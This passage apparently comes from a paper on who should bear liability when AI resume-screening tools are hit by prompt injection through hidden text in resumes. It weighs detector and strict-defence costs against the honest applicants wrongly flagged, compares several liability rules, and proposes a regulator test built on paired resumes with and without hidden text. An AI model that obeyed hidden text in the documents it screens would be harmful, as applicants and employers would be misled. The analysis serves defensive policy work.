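| Detector | 0.25 | 0 | about $1,270 | about $1,270 |
| Detector and strict defence | 0.10 | 192 | $480 | about $19,700 |

If the vendor pays only for injections, it will install the detector and then add the strict defence, which saves it about another $790, or about $4 for each of the 192 honest applicants who lose a label. If the vendor has to pay for both errors, it will stop at the detector. These figures are uncertain, because the detector may miss more than 6% of hidden text and the strict defence might work differently on what remains. But the strict defence would have to do far less harm to honest applicants before it was worth adding.

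The opposite rule, under which a vendor pays only for false rejections, would be just as bad, because the vendor could avoid all liability by having no defence. A court might in effect apply this rule even if the law covered both errors, because a mistaken flag leaves a record in the vendor's logs and a missed injection does not.

None of these models directly addresses honest people whom a defence rejects. Tsoy assumes that safety spending never makes the product less useful. Hay and Spier mention that their model could include safety features that make a product less useful to the customer, but the main harm from a prompt-injection defence would fall on someone else.

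De Chiara and colleagues examined a third rule, under which the operator is liable unless she checks the system's answer, in which case the developer is liable. Under this rule, the operator checks too often and sometimes takes too few worthwhile risks. In some cases she checks only to shift liability to the developer, with no intention of changing her decision. Similarly, an employer that could escape liability by reviewing flagged resumes might have someone click through them, or reject every flagged applicant to be safe.

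A regulator could use one test to measure how often hidden text changes a screening tool's results and how often the tool wrongly flags harmless resumes. It would submit pairs of resumes with and without hidden text, along with ordinary resumes that contain watermarks, white decorative lines and similar oddities. It could charge the vendor according to both error rates and the number of people the tool screens. Applicants would not have to prove what happened to their own applications, but they would receive nothing unless the charges went into a fund to compensate displaced applicants. Even then, the fund would have to divide the money by a general rule, because nobody would know which applicants had lost an interview.
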